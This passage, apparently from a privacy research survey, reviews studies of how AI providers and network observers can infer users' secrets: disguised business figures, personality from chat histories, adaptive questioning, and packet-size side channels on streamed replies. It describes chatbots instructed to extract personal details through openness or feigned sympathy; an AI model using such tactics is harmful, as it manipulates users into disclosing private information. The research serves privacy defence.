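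Firms rarely publish their unit costs, so Li and colleagues generated 300 synthetic firms in six sectors, each with three to eight products. They took the typical gross margin in each sector (the share of the price left after the unit cost) from public figures, mainly US tax statistics. They based prices, sales volumes and the differences between firms on their own assumptions. Five templates turn a firm's numbers into prompts, such as a margin review or a comparison of suppliers. The disguises change the numbers but not the wording, which includes the firm's city.

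The table shows what each disguise does to a jacket that sells for 104.03 and costs the firm 90.01.

| Disguise | Disguise key | Price shown | Cost shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared scaling | One random factor for all amounts | 195.47 | 169.13 |
| Per-field scaling | A separate random factor for each amount | 195.47 | 31.18 |
| Order-preserving | A random map that keeps larger amounts larger | 4,509.19 | 4,416.86 |
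| Preempt | Random noise on each amount | 298 | 81 |

The scaling factors lie between 0.1 and 10. The order-preserving disguise is modeled on a method from *Collaborative LLM Numerical Reasoning with Local Data Protection* (2026). Li and colleagues found no public code for it and filled in several details themselves, so their results apply to their own version. Their version divides a public logarithmic scale into 64 equal intervals and stretches or shrinks each interval at random.

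Li and colleagues tested the method in the released code of Preempt, an existing tool. The method picks a range based on the size of the amount, divides it into 100 steps, and chooses a step at random, with steps near the true amount more likely. A larger value of the parameter *ε* means less noise. The choice of range also reveals information, because Preempt never shows an amount of 100 or more as less than 100. A provider that sees a cost of 81 can therefore infer that the true cost is below 100.

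The attacker in these tests is a program that stands in for a curious provider. It has the method behind each disguise but not the keys. It also has a table of typical prices, costs and margins for each kind of product, and the sector and product class of each query. In the tests with several queries, its input also shows which queries come from the same firm and which number belongs to which product.

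For most of the disguises, the default attacker draws thousands of plausible prices and margins from its table and weights each draw by how probable it makes the numbers shown. When several queries are linked, it multiplies the weights from each query. Its estimate is the median of the weighted draws. An estimated margin counts as correct if it is within 5 percentage points of the true margin, and an estimated unit cost if it is within 10 percent of the true cost.

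### What one prompt reveals

A program that ignored the numbers and always guessed the typical value for the product class got 28.1 percent of margins and 16.0 percent of unit costs right. Shared scaling immediately failed to hide margins, because multiplying price and cost by the same factor leaves the margin unchanged. The jacket's margin is 13.5 percent both before and after scaling, and the attacker recovered every margin in the test.

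The other three disguises seemed to protect margins well. The default attacker's advantage over guessing ranged from −0.6 to +4.4 percentage points, and only the highest figure, for Preempt at *ε* = 2, had a 95 percent interval entirely above zero (1.0 to 7.8). Unit costs were less safe under Preempt, where the advantage was 10.1 points at *ε* = 0.5 and 22.2 at *ε* = 2.

The order-preserving disguise seemed safer than it was partly because the default attacker looks at only one product, even when a prompt shows several. The disguise puts all the amounts in a prompt through the same map, and a stronger attacker that used all of them had an advantage of 10.0 points (2.0 to 18.0) on prompts that listed three products.

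### Sixteen linked prompts

In the main test, 60 of the firms asked 16 questions each. All of a firm's questions included the same product, and the attacker estimated that product's margin and unit cost after 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 queries. Li and colleagues ran each series three times with different random keys, for 180 series in total. Guessing the typical value gets 20.0 percent of margins and 15.0 percent of unit costs right for these products. The results below are for queries that each used a fresh disguise key, and the gains are given with 95 percent intervals.

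| Disguise | Target | Correct after 1 query | Correct after 16 | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared scaling | Unit cost | 27.8% | 68.9% | 41.1 (30.6 to 51.1) |
| Per-field scaling | Unit cost | 18.9% | 57.2% | 38.3 (28.3 to 47.8) |
| Per-field scaling | Margin | 17.8% | 33.9% | 16.1 (7.8 to 23.9) |
| Order-preserving | Margin | 25.0% | 59.4% | 34.4 (23.9 to 45.0) |
| Order-preserving | Unit cost | 20.6% | 26.7% | 6.1 (−3.3 to 15.0) |
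| Preempt, *ε* = 2 | Margin | 18.9% | 51.1% | 32.2 (23.3 to 41.7) |

More noise slowed the leak under Preempt. The margin gain fell from 16.7 points (8.3 to 25.0) at *ε* = 1 to 8.3 points (2.2 to 15.0) at *ε* = 0.5. Li and colleagues also tested enough noise that almost nothing could leak except the choice of range. The gain from sixteen queries was then less than 2 points on either target, because the provider learns the same range each time.

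Under the order-preserving disguise, the attacker's accuracy on unit costs did not rise steadily with the number of queries. It was 20.6 percent after one query and after two, 19.4 percent after four, 17.8 percent after eight and 26.7 percent after sixteen. The drop between two and eight queries amounts to about five of the 180 series, well within the margin of error. It also does not mean that leakage fell, because this attacker uses an approximation and its median estimate is not always the guess most likely to be within 10 percent.

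It is unclear whether unit costs leak at all under this disguise. An attacker that used all the products in each prompt gained 17.2 points (interval 6.1 to 28.3) on the same firms, but it gained nothing on a new sample of firms (−2.2 points, −12.8 to 8.9).

Margins probably leak more because of how the map works. The jacket's shown cost depends on the sum of dozens of random interval widths. The gap between the shown price and the shown cost depends on only one or two of them, and this gap carries information about the margin.

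### Fresh keys and reused keys

For these disguises, drawing a new key for every query was usually less safe than reusing an old one, because each new key gives the provider another independent view of the same numbers.

A fair comparison of fresh and reused maps needs an attacker that can benefit from reuse. The default attacker can't, because with one reused map it would see the same price and cost 16 times. Li and colleagues therefore used a joint attacker, which combines the amounts for all the products shown under one map. It got 23.9 percent of margins right after one query. After 16 queries, it got 53.9 percent right with fresh maps and 24.4 percent with a reused map. The gain was 29.4 points larger with fresh maps (18.3 to 40.6).

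A more exact attacker, which also modelled how the software rounds the displayed numbers, gained 5.6 points with a reused map (−3.3 to 14.4). Reusing a map may therefore leak somewhat more than the joint attacker recovered. Even so, the joint attacker's gain with fresh maps was 24.4 points larger (9.4 to 38.3).

Their first theorem is that a reused key limits what any number of queries can reveal. The software could use the key to disguise every amount the firm will ever show and write the unrounded results in one list. Each query would then show part of that list, perhaps rounded. Anyone with the list could produce all the queries from it, so the queries can't reveal more than the list does, however many there are.

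The theorem requires that the true amounts stay the same and that an amount's disguised value does not depend on which other amounts appear with it. The firm must also decide in advance which amounts each query will show, so the theorem doesn't cover follow-up questions based on an earlier answer. It also doesn't cover the wording of the prompts.

The limit can also be too high to help. Under shared scaling, the list contains every margin exactly, so reusing the key protects none of them. The list may also reveal more than the first prompt did, because later prompts can show other products. This would explain the 8.9-point rise in unit-cost recovery under a reused shared factor, although the interval (−2.2 to 20.6) includes zero. Systems that collect usage statistics sometimes reuse one noisy report per value for the same reason a firm might reuse a key.

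### How fresh scaling keys narrow the range

With fresh scaling keys there is no such limit. Multiplying a price by a random key shifts the price's logarithm by a random amount. Over many queries, the distribution of the shown prices' logarithms matches that of the keys' logarithms, shifted by the logarithm of the true price. Any nonzero shift changes a probability distribution, so with enough queries the provider can work out the shift and therefore the price. Li and colleagues prove that the provider's belief settles on the true price whatever distribution the keys come from, as long as the provider knows that distribution and sees the amounts without rounding.

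They also calculate how quickly queries narrow the range of possible prices when keys are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. If the jacket's price appears as 195.47 and the factor lies between 0.1 and 10, the true price must be between 19.55 and 1,954.70. If the price appears as 52.02 in the next query, the true price must also be between 5.20 and 520.20. Together, the two queries narrow the range to between 19.55 and 520.20.

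Let *L* be the width of the range after one query on the natural logarithmic scale, which is ln 100, or 4.61. After *n* queries, the possible range is *L* minus the distance between the largest and smallest keys drawn so far, also in logarithms. On average, the largest of *n* evenly distributed draws lies *n*/(*n* + 1) of the way along the scale and the smallest 1/(*n* + 1) of the way, so the expected width is

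$$\mathbb{E}[W_n]=L-L\,\frac{n-1}{n+1}=\frac{2L}{n+1}$$

| Queries | Expected width | Highest possible price divided by lowest |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.61 | 100 |
| 2 | 3.07 | 22 |
| 4 | 1.84 | 6.3 |
| 8 | 1.02 | 2.8 |
| 16 | 0.54 | 1.7 |

The last column converts the expected width into a ratio. Halving the error of an average of noisy measurements usually takes four times as many measurements. Here, doubling a long series of queries almost halves the range, because one unusually large or small key rules out many prices at once. Each halving leaks about one bit, so leakage grows with the logarithm of the number of queries, as does the counting bound for a repeated query.

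The attacker did much better at the start than the range suggests, because it already had a rough estimate of what a jacket costs. Under shared scaling, its median error in estimating the first key was about 23 percent after one query and 7 percent after sixteen.

### Disguises that reveal only rank

Fresh keys are sometimes harmless. Suppose the software draws one random value for each amount in a prompt, sorts both lists and matches them in order. The true amounts then affect the values shown only through their order. Two firms whose amounts have the same order therefore have identical rows in the channel table, and an observer cannot tell them apart, however many fresh draws the observer sees.

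The order of the numbers can be sensitive too. It shows, for example, whether a product sells for less than it costs. But the order is all the provider learns from the numbers.

The order-preserving disguise that Li and colleagues tested does not have this protection, because its 64 intervals have fixed places on a public scale, so where a value tends to land depends on its size as well as its rank. Order-preserving disguises can also differ widely in safety. When Li and colleagues tried other rules for stretching the intervals, the gain in margin recovery ranged from 12.2 to 51.1 points. With the most even stretching, the attacker got 46.1 percent of margins right after one query and 97.2 percent after sixteen.

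### Other firms and stronger attackers

Testing one attacker gives only a lower bound on what a provider could recover, because a better program might recover more from the same information. When Li and colleagues replaced the default attacker's approximation for the order-preserving disguise with a more accurate one, margin recovery after 16 queries rose from 59.4 to 69.4 percent. A disguise that defeats the default attacker may therefore still be unsafe.

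A different problem is that the synthetic firms and the attacker's table of typical values come from the same generator. Li and colleagues tested the effect of this by giving the attacker tables from three other population models and by letting prices and costs drift by up to 5 percent between queries. The main gains remained, except for Preempt at *ε* = 0.5. With a 5 percent drift, the order-preserving disguise still had a margin gain of 33.3 points (22.2 to 43.9).

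Preempt's results also differed by sector. Bakeries gave up almost no further margins over 16 queries, because Preempt's noise swamps prices of a few dollars, while for construction subcontractors the gain was 38.1 points at *ε* = 2. These comparisons make it more likely that fresh keys also leak in real use, but the researchers chose how the firms would vary, so the rates don't measure how likely a real bakery's provider is to find out its margins.

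The wording may be the least realistic part of the synthetic prompts. Li and colleagues had two open language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-32B, read the text for clues about prices, and this improved recovery by at most 2.5 points. Even knowing the true price level of the firm's city would have added at most 2.3 points. But a real owner might complain about thin margins or name a supplier, and much stronger models exist now, so the test gives little reason to think that real prompts are safe once their numbers are disguised.

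### Inferring personal details from longer histories

No formula describes how an observer infers facts from ordinary writing, so researchers have a model guess facts about a writer and compare the guesses with known answers. In 2024, *Language Models Model Us* tested GPT-3.5 on dating-profile essays of about 300 words. The model identified the writer's gender 86 percent of the time and ethnicity 82 percent of the time, compared with about 50 and 60 percent for a baseline. Its probability estimates for age and sexual orientation were no better than the baseline's. The paper left open how quickly such inferences improve with more text.

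The same post describes an early experiment by another research group, which trained simple classifiers to infer details about users, such as age and education, from a chatbot's internal activity. As 19 people chatted with it, the classifiers' average accuracy rose from about 55 to 80 percent. The participants could see the estimates as they typed, which may have affected what they wrote.

In a larger study of real chat histories, *Can LLMs Infer Conversational Agent Users' Personality Traits from Chat History?*, Cögendez, Zimmermann and Zufferey (2026) collected 62,090 ChatGPT conversations from 668 people, about 93 each, and trained a small language model to sort people into three levels of each personality trait. The model did better than chance in several cases but not all. For extraversion, accuracy was 44 percent above the baseline in conversations about relationships and personal reflection,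 so what people talk about matters as well as how much they write. Desmarais (2026), in *AI can predict your personality from chat history, study finds*, reports that accuracy reached 61 percent at most and that longer histories gave the best results. The benefit of longer histories fits the theory, but this result does not show whether accuracy improves steadily or levels off.

In *Disclosure Begets Disclosure*, Kaneko, Arai and Baldwin (2026) followed the same simulated users over time. They gave a language model 300 profiles from US census data, each with 24 attributes such as age, income and health insurance. The model played each person in 80 sessions with an AI assistant. After every fifth session, the assistant's model tried to infer all 24 attributes from summaries of the sessions so far. The experiment compared an assistant that could read those summaries during the conversation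 with one that could not.

By the later sessions, the records of assistants with memory revealed more attributes than those of assistants without it, and the gap generally widened over time. Early in the series, the records of assistants with memory sometimes revealed fewer attributes, for up to about half of the 80 sessions with one model. Users wrote less when the assistant remembered them, so the record grew more slowly at first. Later, the assistant's replies repeated details from earlier sessions, and users confirmed them. Leakage from a growing history therefore depends on what people say in each message as well as on how many messages they send.

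The model was still inferring new attributes midway through the series. In the runs with memory, it inferred 96 of every 1,000 attributes for the first time between sessions 41 and 50, or about two per user. Stronger models recovered more from the same records, so these figures also understate what a capable observer could learn.

Simulated users can't show how quickly real people reveal personal information. A simulated user that starts with a list of 24 facts may mention them more or less often than a person would, and it does not get bored, lie to a chatbot or stop using it. Kaneko and colleagues ran a small trial with eight people, and for all eight, the model inferred more attributes for the first time in the sessions with memory. This supports the direction of the result, but eight people are too few to estimate its size.

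None of these studies measured how quickly a model infers a fixed purpose like the chemist's. The closest experiment, *StreamProfileBench* (Wang, Duan and colleagues, 2026), concerned interests, which change. It used public posts by more than 7,000 people on five Chinese social media platforms over 30 days. Models read each person's posts in batches, updated a written profile after each batch, and predicted which topics the person would post about next.

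More history helped some models but not others. For DeepSeek-v3.2 and MiniMax-M2.5, the advantage of carrying the profile forward grew from the second batch onwards. Gemini-3-Flash, the most accurate model, did about as well without the old profile. All the models tended to select outdated interests, wrongly picking 48 to 72 percent of the topics that people had dropped.

The way a model reads a history also affects how well it predicts future topics. DeepSeek-v3.2 identified 44.4 percent of them when it read the posts in batches but only 38.9 percent when it read the same posts all at once, so the shortfall comes from the model. The chemist can't rely on such failures, since another model may read the same history better. Her goal also stays the same, so her early queries remain useful evidence long after a post about a hobby would be out of date.

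## Experiments in which questions or answers adapt

According to the proofs, an observer who chooses each question based on earlier answers sometimes needs far fewer questions. To measure this advantage in practice, one would compare conversations of equal length, some with adaptive questions and some with questions fixed in advance. The experiments below come close to this design in some respects, but none matches it completely.

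### Choosing the most informative question

*BED-LLM* (Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues, 2025) tested a way of choosing questions in the game of 20 Questions. One language model has 20 questions to identify a hidden target, such as an okapi, and another answers yes or no. The questioner knows the target's category but has no list of possible targets. The targets were 100 animals, 100 celebrities and 100 miscellaneous things.

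Before each question, the questioner lists about 15 possible targets, and the method discards any that conflict with earlier answers. The questioner then writes up to 15 candidate questions, and the method estimates the expected information gain of each. This gain is the uncertainty about the answer minus the uncertainty that would remain if the questioner knew the target. It equals the mutual information between the target and the answer, so the method selects the question expected to leak the most.

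The second part of the calculation screens out irrelevant questions. Suppose an AI system is trying to determine whether the chemist's membrane is for a fuel cell or a desalination plant. It can't predict whether she prefers to work in the mornings, but knowing her goal wouldn't help, so asking about that has an expected gain of zero. Asking whether the membrane has to conduct protons has an expected gain of close to 1 bit, because her goal almost determines the answer.

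The table shows how often GPT-4o had identified the target by the end of the game.

| How GPT-4o chose each question | Animals | Celebrities | Things |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrote one question directly | 45% | 45% | 34% |
| Reasoned first, then wrote one question | 62% | 63% | 49% |
| Picked from the candidates by its own judgement | 70% | 50% | 42% |
| Took the candidate that split the possible targets most evenly | 83% | 63% | 40% |
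| Took the candidate with the highest expected information gain | 93% | 86% | 64% |

The standard errors are at most 5 percentage points. Across six models and the three categories, the method raised the success rate by an average of 37.4 points over writing one question directly.

That average reflects several changes at once, because the full method also checks possible targets against the earlier answers. Comparing the third row with the last is a fairer test of question choice, because those two methods write candidate questions and check targets in the same way and differ only in how they choose among the candidates. Expected information gain did better in all 18 combinations of model and category, by 16 to 55 points. Both methods had a limit of 20 questions, so longer conversations can't explain the difference.

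But this is the value of choosing questions well, not of adapting them, because every row in the table describes an adaptive questioner. Even the simplest one read the earlier answers before it wrote the next question. A fixed list would contain the same 20 questions for an okapi and a honey bee, and a question about hooves is wasted once the answer to "Is it an insect?" is yes. The loss from using a fixed list could be large, as with the temperature thresholds for the 16 membranes, or small if most of the useful questions apply to every target.

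Choudhury and colleagues extended the games to 50 questions with one model, Qwen2.5-72B. Choosing questions by expected information gain gave a higher success rate at every turn, but the gap narrowed in the later turns as the other methods solved the easier targets. Good question choice therefore sped up identification more than it raised the final success rate.

### Bits per question

If the 100 animals in these games are equally likely, the secret contains 6.64 bits. By Fano's inequality, the yes-or-no answers must leak at least 5.8 of those bits for a questioner to name the right animal 93 percent of the time, an average of 0.29 bits per question over 20 questions. At a success rate of 45 percent, the minimum is 2.0 bits, or 0.10 per question.

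Both figures could be well below the true leakage. The calculation counts only information that separates the 100 animals from one another, so even perfect identification would give 0.33 bits per question. The questioner did not have a list of these animals and used some of its questions to rule out others.

Min-entropy leakage gives a simpler comparison, because a blind guess is equally likely to be right under both methods and that chance cancels out. The better method raised the success rate from 45 to 93 percent, a factor of 2.07. Judged by the guesses the model actually made, it therefore gained log₂ 2.07, or 1.05, more bits over the whole game.

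The models also failed to use some of the information in the answers. When Choudhury and colleagues kept the rule for choosing questions but dropped the check on possible targets, GPT-4o's success rate with animals fell from 93 to 25 percent. In one game, a smaller version of the model still listed Rosa Parks and Angela Davis as possible targets after the answers indicated that the person was male. A more careful reader might have identified the target from the same answers, so a failed guess does not show that the transcript was safe.

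The researchers also tried a secret more like a person's purpose. They had a model write 200 descriptions of people's taste in films, based on real ratings. A second model then played each person and answered five multiple-choice questions, and the questioner recommended ten films. The simulated person rated the recommendations higher when the questioner had used expected information gain, but the direct questioner came closer here than in 20 Questions.

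Choosing the question with the least predictable answer gave no improvement over direct questioning. People's answers about taste are often uncertain in ways unrelated to films, such as which ice cream they like, and this rule treats relevant and irrelevant uncertainty alike. With five options, each answer could leak up to 2.32 bits, but the ratings don't measure how much of that the questioner obtained.

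### Training models to ask

The method takes a lot of computation, because the questioner has to test many imagined answers before each turn. In *Amortising Bayesian Experimental Design for Sequential Information Gathering in LLMs*, Hartmann, Harvey and colleagues (2026) trained models to ask informative questions without this computation. During training, a model played 20 Questions and wrote eight alternative continuations from each point in a game. The researchers rewarded correct guesses, penalised all other questions and, in the second half of training, added a reward for expected information gain.

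The researchers tested two sizes of the Qwen2.5 model on animals and plants, two categories left out of training. The 7-billion-parameter model more than doubled its success rate, while the 14-billion-parameter model improved by only 4.2 points on animals and 1.8 on plants. Neither took longer to generate a question than before training, and both were 25 to 36 times faster than the researchers' own version of the earlier method. A provider could therefore build this skill into an ordinary assistant without a delay that users would notice.

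It is less clear that the trained models asked more revealing questions. The smaller model also began to name specific targets earlier, which wins games even if its other questions are no better. Hartmann and colleagues did not separate the effects of the two rewards.

Their results also cast some doubt on how widely the earlier gains apply. With their version of the earlier method, the 14-billion-parameter model did worse on animals than it did with no help. Choudhury and colleagues had found gains on animals for every model they tested, including one with 8 billion parameters that improved from 8 to 63 percent. Scoring may explain the discrepancy, since Hartmann and colleagues required the questioner to name the target in one of its 20 questions, whereas Choudhury and colleagues asked for a separate best guess after each answer.

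The trained models also played a doctor who questions a simulated patient before answering a medical question. The smaller model's accuracy rose from 46.7 to 47.6 percent, and the larger model's from 54.1 to 54.2 percent. So learning to find hidden animals does not necessarily make a model much better at questioning a patient, and there is little reason to expect the same training to help it much in finding out what a chemist is working on.

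### Chatbots designed to collect personal details

Real people can refuse to answer, lie or change the subject. *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information* (Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial with 502 people, almost all of whom had used ChatGPT. Each person had one conversation, on any topic they liked, with one of 12 chatbots built from three open models and four sets of instructions. The researchers told participants the full purpose of the study only at the end, and let them withdraw their data.

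| Chatbot | Instructions | Details disclosed | Participants with verified false details |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Chat as usual | Fewest | 3 |
| Direct | Ask openly for personal details | Most | 16 |
| User-benefit | Help first, then ask | Most | 17 |
| Reciprocal | Help, offer sympathy and share stories, then ask | In between | 4 |

A program counted the personal details in each conversation, using 103 categories. All three chatbots designed to collect details obtained significantly more than the ordinary one, which rarely asked for any. The direct and user-benefit chatbots did not differ significantly from each other. People most often gave their age, hobbies and country, and less often mentioned more sensitive facts such as income or health.

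Seventy participants said they had given false information. The researchers could compare the conversation with the recruitment platform's records for 41 of them, and 40 of those had given false details. Of those 40, 33 had talked to the direct or user-benefit chatbot. Some participants who talked to these chatbots said they felt interrogated, and others gave only an age range or a made-up name.

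Zhan and colleagues consider the reciprocal chatbot the most effective because people trusted it about as much as the ordinary one and seldom lied to it. This is plausible, but the main count includes both true and false details, so the trial does not show which chatbot collected the most true information.

Lying can greatly reduce the number of bits an answer leaks. If the chemist had two equally likely goals and truthfully answered a direct question about which one she had, she would leak 1 bit. If she lied 30 percent of the time whichever goal she had, her answer would leak only 0.12 bits. The two answers would be equal in a count of details.

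The published counts are totals for whole conversations, so they do not show how quickly people disclosed details, but the researchers' reading of the dialogues gives some idea. The chatbots based on Mistral-7B, which collected the least, usually asked for personal details in the first two or three exchanges, then drifted into only answering the user. Those based on two Llama models kept asking, and the larger of the two, which often asked several questions at once, collected the most. Users who were willing to share early on apparently did not keep volunteering as much once the questions stopped.

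### Separating adaptation from length

A longer conversation gives people more chances to disclose something, and the trial's totals are not adjusted for length. Much of the gap between the ordinary chatbot and the others probably comes from how often they asked for personal details. The other three asked about equally often, so the differences among them more likely come from how they asked. Participants reported that the reciprocal chatbot's questions followed from what they had just said, while the direct and user-benefit chatbots sometimes asked for a name or contact details in the middle of an unrelated discussion.

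The trial also included 50 new participants who received a form instead of a conversation. The form offered a more personalised chatbot in return for details such as age, city and income, and people could skip it entirely. Only 12 of the 50 (24 percent) disclosed anything, compared with 97.5 percent for the user-benefit chatbot and 93 percent for the reciprocal one, both based on the largest model.

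Comparing response rates per request removes some of the effect of length. Participants answered 84 percent of the user-benefit chatbot's explicit requests for personal details and 88 percent of the reciprocal chatbot's. On the form, 76 percent of people left every field blank, so the average share of fields completed was at most 24 percent. People were therefore far more likely to answer a given request in a conversation than on the form, and the number of requests alone can't explain the difference in disclosure.

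Comparing the form with the chatbots still doesn't isolate the effect of adaptivity. The form is the closest thing in the trial to a fixed list of questions, but it differs from the chatbots in other ways. People could skip the whole form with one click, but they had to avoid each of a chatbot's questions separately. The chatbots also gave advice, so people had already received some help when the next question came. A better control would be a chatbot that gives the same help but asks everyone the same scripted personal questions in the same order.

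The earlier experiment with simulated users, in which assistants either could or could not read summaries of past sessions, is a closer match in one respect. Both groups had 80 sessions, so the number of sessions can't explain why the records of assistants with memory eventually revealed more. But both kinds of assistant could adapt within a session, so the comparison measures only what adapting to earlier sessions adds, and only for users simulated by language models.

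### When the secret is in the model

In other experiments, a person instead tries to learn something from a model. Kaneko and Baldwin (2025), in *Bits Leaked per Query*, predicted that the number of queries needed varies inversely with the number of bits each reply leaks. They found that adaptive querying closely matched this prediction, while non-adaptive querying did not and needed far more queries.

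The adaptive and non-adaptive groups also used different procedures for writing queries, so adaptivity may not be the only reason for the gap. Even so, the result suggests that a leak helps someone more if they can use each reply to improve the next query.

The inverse relationship between leakage per query and the number of queries needed does not depend on who holds the secret. With the chemist's 0.6 cue, an observer needs 67 queries to be right about her goal 95 percent of the time. A 0.55 cue leaks about a quarter as much per query, so the observer needs about 270, or four times as many.

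The exact formula is less reliable than the proportion. For an error probability *ε* and a leakage of *I* bits per query, Kaneko and Baldwin state that no strategy can succeed with fewer than

$$\frac{\log_2(1/\varepsilon)}{I}$$

queries. This can't be true in general. If a secret contains one bit and a single honest answer reveals it, one query is enough, but the formula requires at least seven for an error of 1 percent. For the chemist's 0.6 cue and an error of 5 percent, it gives 149 queries, more than twice the true number. She would be wrong to treat that as a period of safety. The minimum of 25 from the additive bound and Fano's inequality is looser, but it is valid.

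The reversal of roles matters more for the comparison between adaptive and non-adaptive querying. In Kaneko and Baldwin's experiments, the person who wants the information writes the queries and can adjust them to reveal more. An AI system that only reads the chemist's messages can't do this, because she chooses the questions to suit her project, whether or not they reveal much about it. The system gains the advantage of an adaptive querier only when it asks her questions or shapes its answers to draw out a particular kind of reply.

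Even then, a person would be harder to question repeatedly than a model. A sender can give a model thousands of versions of the same question and start a new conversation whenever one goes badly. The chemist would notice repeated questions about her purpose and might stop answering or begin to lie, as many participants did with the direct chatbots. Bits per query would then fall as the questioning went on, so an estimate of how many more questions the system needed would be too low if it were based on the rate in the first few exchanges.

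## Observations of deployed services

In the experiments described so far, the observer could read the conversation. Someone watching the network between the chemist and an AI service usually sees only encrypted packets, but the sizes and times of those packets still depend on what she asks. Researchers have tested how much this traffic reveals, often on commercial services but mostly with scripted questions. The main sources on what real people do over weeks or months are logs of searches, browsing and chats, and the statistics that devices send to their makers.

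### Topics from encrypted conversations

Language models generate text in tokens (words or pieces of words), and many services send each token as soon as the model produces it. Encryption hides the text but adds only a constant to its length, so packet sizes reveal the token lengths. Weiss, Ayzenshteyn and Mirsky (2024) trained a language model to reconstruct replies from these lengths. They recovered 27 percent of responses and inferred the topic of 53 percent, according to *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026).

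In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) of Microsoft tried to detect a single topic in traffic from 28 commercially hosted models. They wrote 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal and sent each version 100 times. They mixed these with up to 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora, then trained classifiers on the sizes and timing of the reply packets. They tested the classifiers on wordings not used in training.

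The score is roughly the classifier's average precision over all levels of recall. Precision is the share of flagged conversations that are about the topic, and recall is the share of conversations about the topic that the classifier flags. Random guessing would score about 46 percent, because about 46 percent of the captured conversations were about money laundering. The best classifier scored above 98 percent for 12 of the 28 models, although the paper's text gives the number as 17. The lowest score was 71.2 percent, for Amazon's Nova Lite.

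A network operator looking for a rare topic would care most about false alarms. McDonald and Bar Or projected their results to traffic with 10,000 other conversations for every one about money laundering. For 17 models, they projected that an observer could find a fifth of the money laundering conversations with no false alarms, and for eight of these models, the observer could find half.

These projections rest on very few observations. For four models, the projected precision falls from 100 percent at a recall of one fifth to 10.5 percent at a recall of one half. A single false alarm among about 2,300 background questions would produce this drop, because with 10,000 background conversations for every target conversation, it amounts to 4.3 false alarms per target. Even a test with no false alarms in 2,300 questions can't rule out an actual false-alarm rate of one in 780 at the 95 percent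 confidence level. At that rate, an observer who caught half the target conversations would have a precision below 4 percent. McDonald and Bar Or recommend reading the projections conservatively.

An observer who can link conversations from the same user could compensate for many false alarms. Suppose a classifier flags half of the conversations about a topic and one in 2,300 other conversations, and that one user in 10,000 is working on the topic and discusses nothing else. An observer who sees one flagged conversation can be only about 10 percent sure that it came from that user. A second flagged conversation from the same person raises this to about 99 percent. The calculation assumes that false alarms are independent, which would be wrong for a person whose ordinary questions resemble the topic. McDonald and Bar Or expect repeated observation to help, but they tested only single questions.

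For GPT-4o on Microsoft's servers, detection improved with training on more of the roughly 121,000 captured conversations. *PersonaFingerprint* (2026), which studied web browsing by simulated people, likewise reports that accuracy rose quickly with more training examples for each type of user. More training data improves the observer's estimate of the channel table, whereas leakage in the proofs grows because a longer stream gives the observer more observations from the channel.

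### Packet sizes, timing and order

McDonald and Bar Or also trained classifiers on sizes alone and on times alone. The table gives the best score for each kind of data.

| Model | Tokens per packet (estimate) | Sizes only | Times only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 1 | 100.0% | 64.3% | 99.9% |
| GPT-4o mini (OpenAI) | 1 | 98.6% | 76.7% | 98.6% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 6 | 80.1% | 80.0% | 91.2% |
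| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 55 | 81.6% | 82.8% | 83.5% |

When a service sends one token at a time, the sizes reveal nearly everything, so the times add almost nothing. Grouping tokens makes the sizes less informative, and the times then become about as useful as the sizes. For Claude 3 Haiku, using both worked much better than using either alone, so each carried information that the other lacked.

Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, separated more kinds of data, using ten models on their own servers. Their classifiers sorted replies into six categories of request, such as summarising, writing code and solving mathematical problems. With all the reply data, they were right 67.4 percent of the time on prompts left out of training, compared with 16.7 percent for random guessing. (The paper's abstract gives 76.7 percent.)

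| Data from the reply | Accuracy from this alone | Points lost without it |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | 55.4% | 7.3 |
| Packet sizes | 49.1% | 8.3 |
| Total volume | 37.1% | 0.1 |
| Order | 36.6% | 1.7 |

The two columns differ because the kinds of data overlap. The first column measures what each kind reveals by itself, like the first term in the chain rule, and the second measures what it adds to the others, like the last term. Timing seems most important by the first measure and packet size by the second. Total volume by itself gives results well above chance but adds almost nothing to the other kinds.

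By Fano's inequality, an accuracy of 67.4 percent over six equally common categories requires at least 0.92 bits of mutual information per reply, out of a possible 2.58. This figure is a poor guide to how much one reply would reveal about the chemist's membrane, because a category such as "writing code" is much broader than her goal and each category had only ten prompts.

Pouryousef and colleagues also estimated mutual information directly, with the identity of the model as the secret. Since there were ten models, the secret contains at most 3.32 bits. The number of bytes in each burst of packets leaked 3.02 bits, the gaps between packets 1.68 and the packet rates 1.25. These add up to 5.95 bits, more than the secret contains, because the measurements largely contain the same information.

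"Order" here means the order of packets within one reply. Neither experiment measured what an observer could learn from the order of the chemist's questions or from how long she waits between them.

### What the providers changed

McDonald and Bar Or told the providers about the problem in June 2025. OpenAI and xAI introduced fixes in August, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October. Other providers declined to act or had not replied by November. All the results above come from traffic captured before these fixes.

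OpenAI and Microsoft adopted random padding, which adds text of random length to each piece of a reply. In a test on GPT-4o mini, padding lowered the detection score from 97.5 to 92.9 percent. McDonald and Bar Or nevertheless judge that the remaining leakage is probably no longer a practical risk with current methods. Sending tokens in groups of five removed most of the risk for most of the models they tested, but for GPT-4o mini the score fell only from 98.2 to 94.8 percent. Inserting fake packets had a similar effect on that model and typically doubled or tripled the traffic.

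The fixes also do not protect every product built on these models. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *NetEcho*, examined seven common ways of deploying a language model and found full defences in only one. Some large vendors padded the traffic of their own web chatbots but not the connections that other companies' applications use. They trained classifiers on 10,000 samples each from medical and legal applications, and the classifiers identified a conversation's topic about 90 percent of the time.

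They then tried to reconstruct whole conversations. Their attacker uses the same application as the victim, records the traffic from many sample conversations, and finds the samples whose traffic most resembles the victim's. A language model drafts a conversation that fits the observed traffic and revises it repeatedly. By the researchers' measure, this recovered an average of about 70 percent of the information in a conversation. They also report a success rate of 95 percent, but they count any reconstruction with a semantic similarity of 50 percent or more as a success, so some may be loose paraphrases.

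### Longer trails from AI agents

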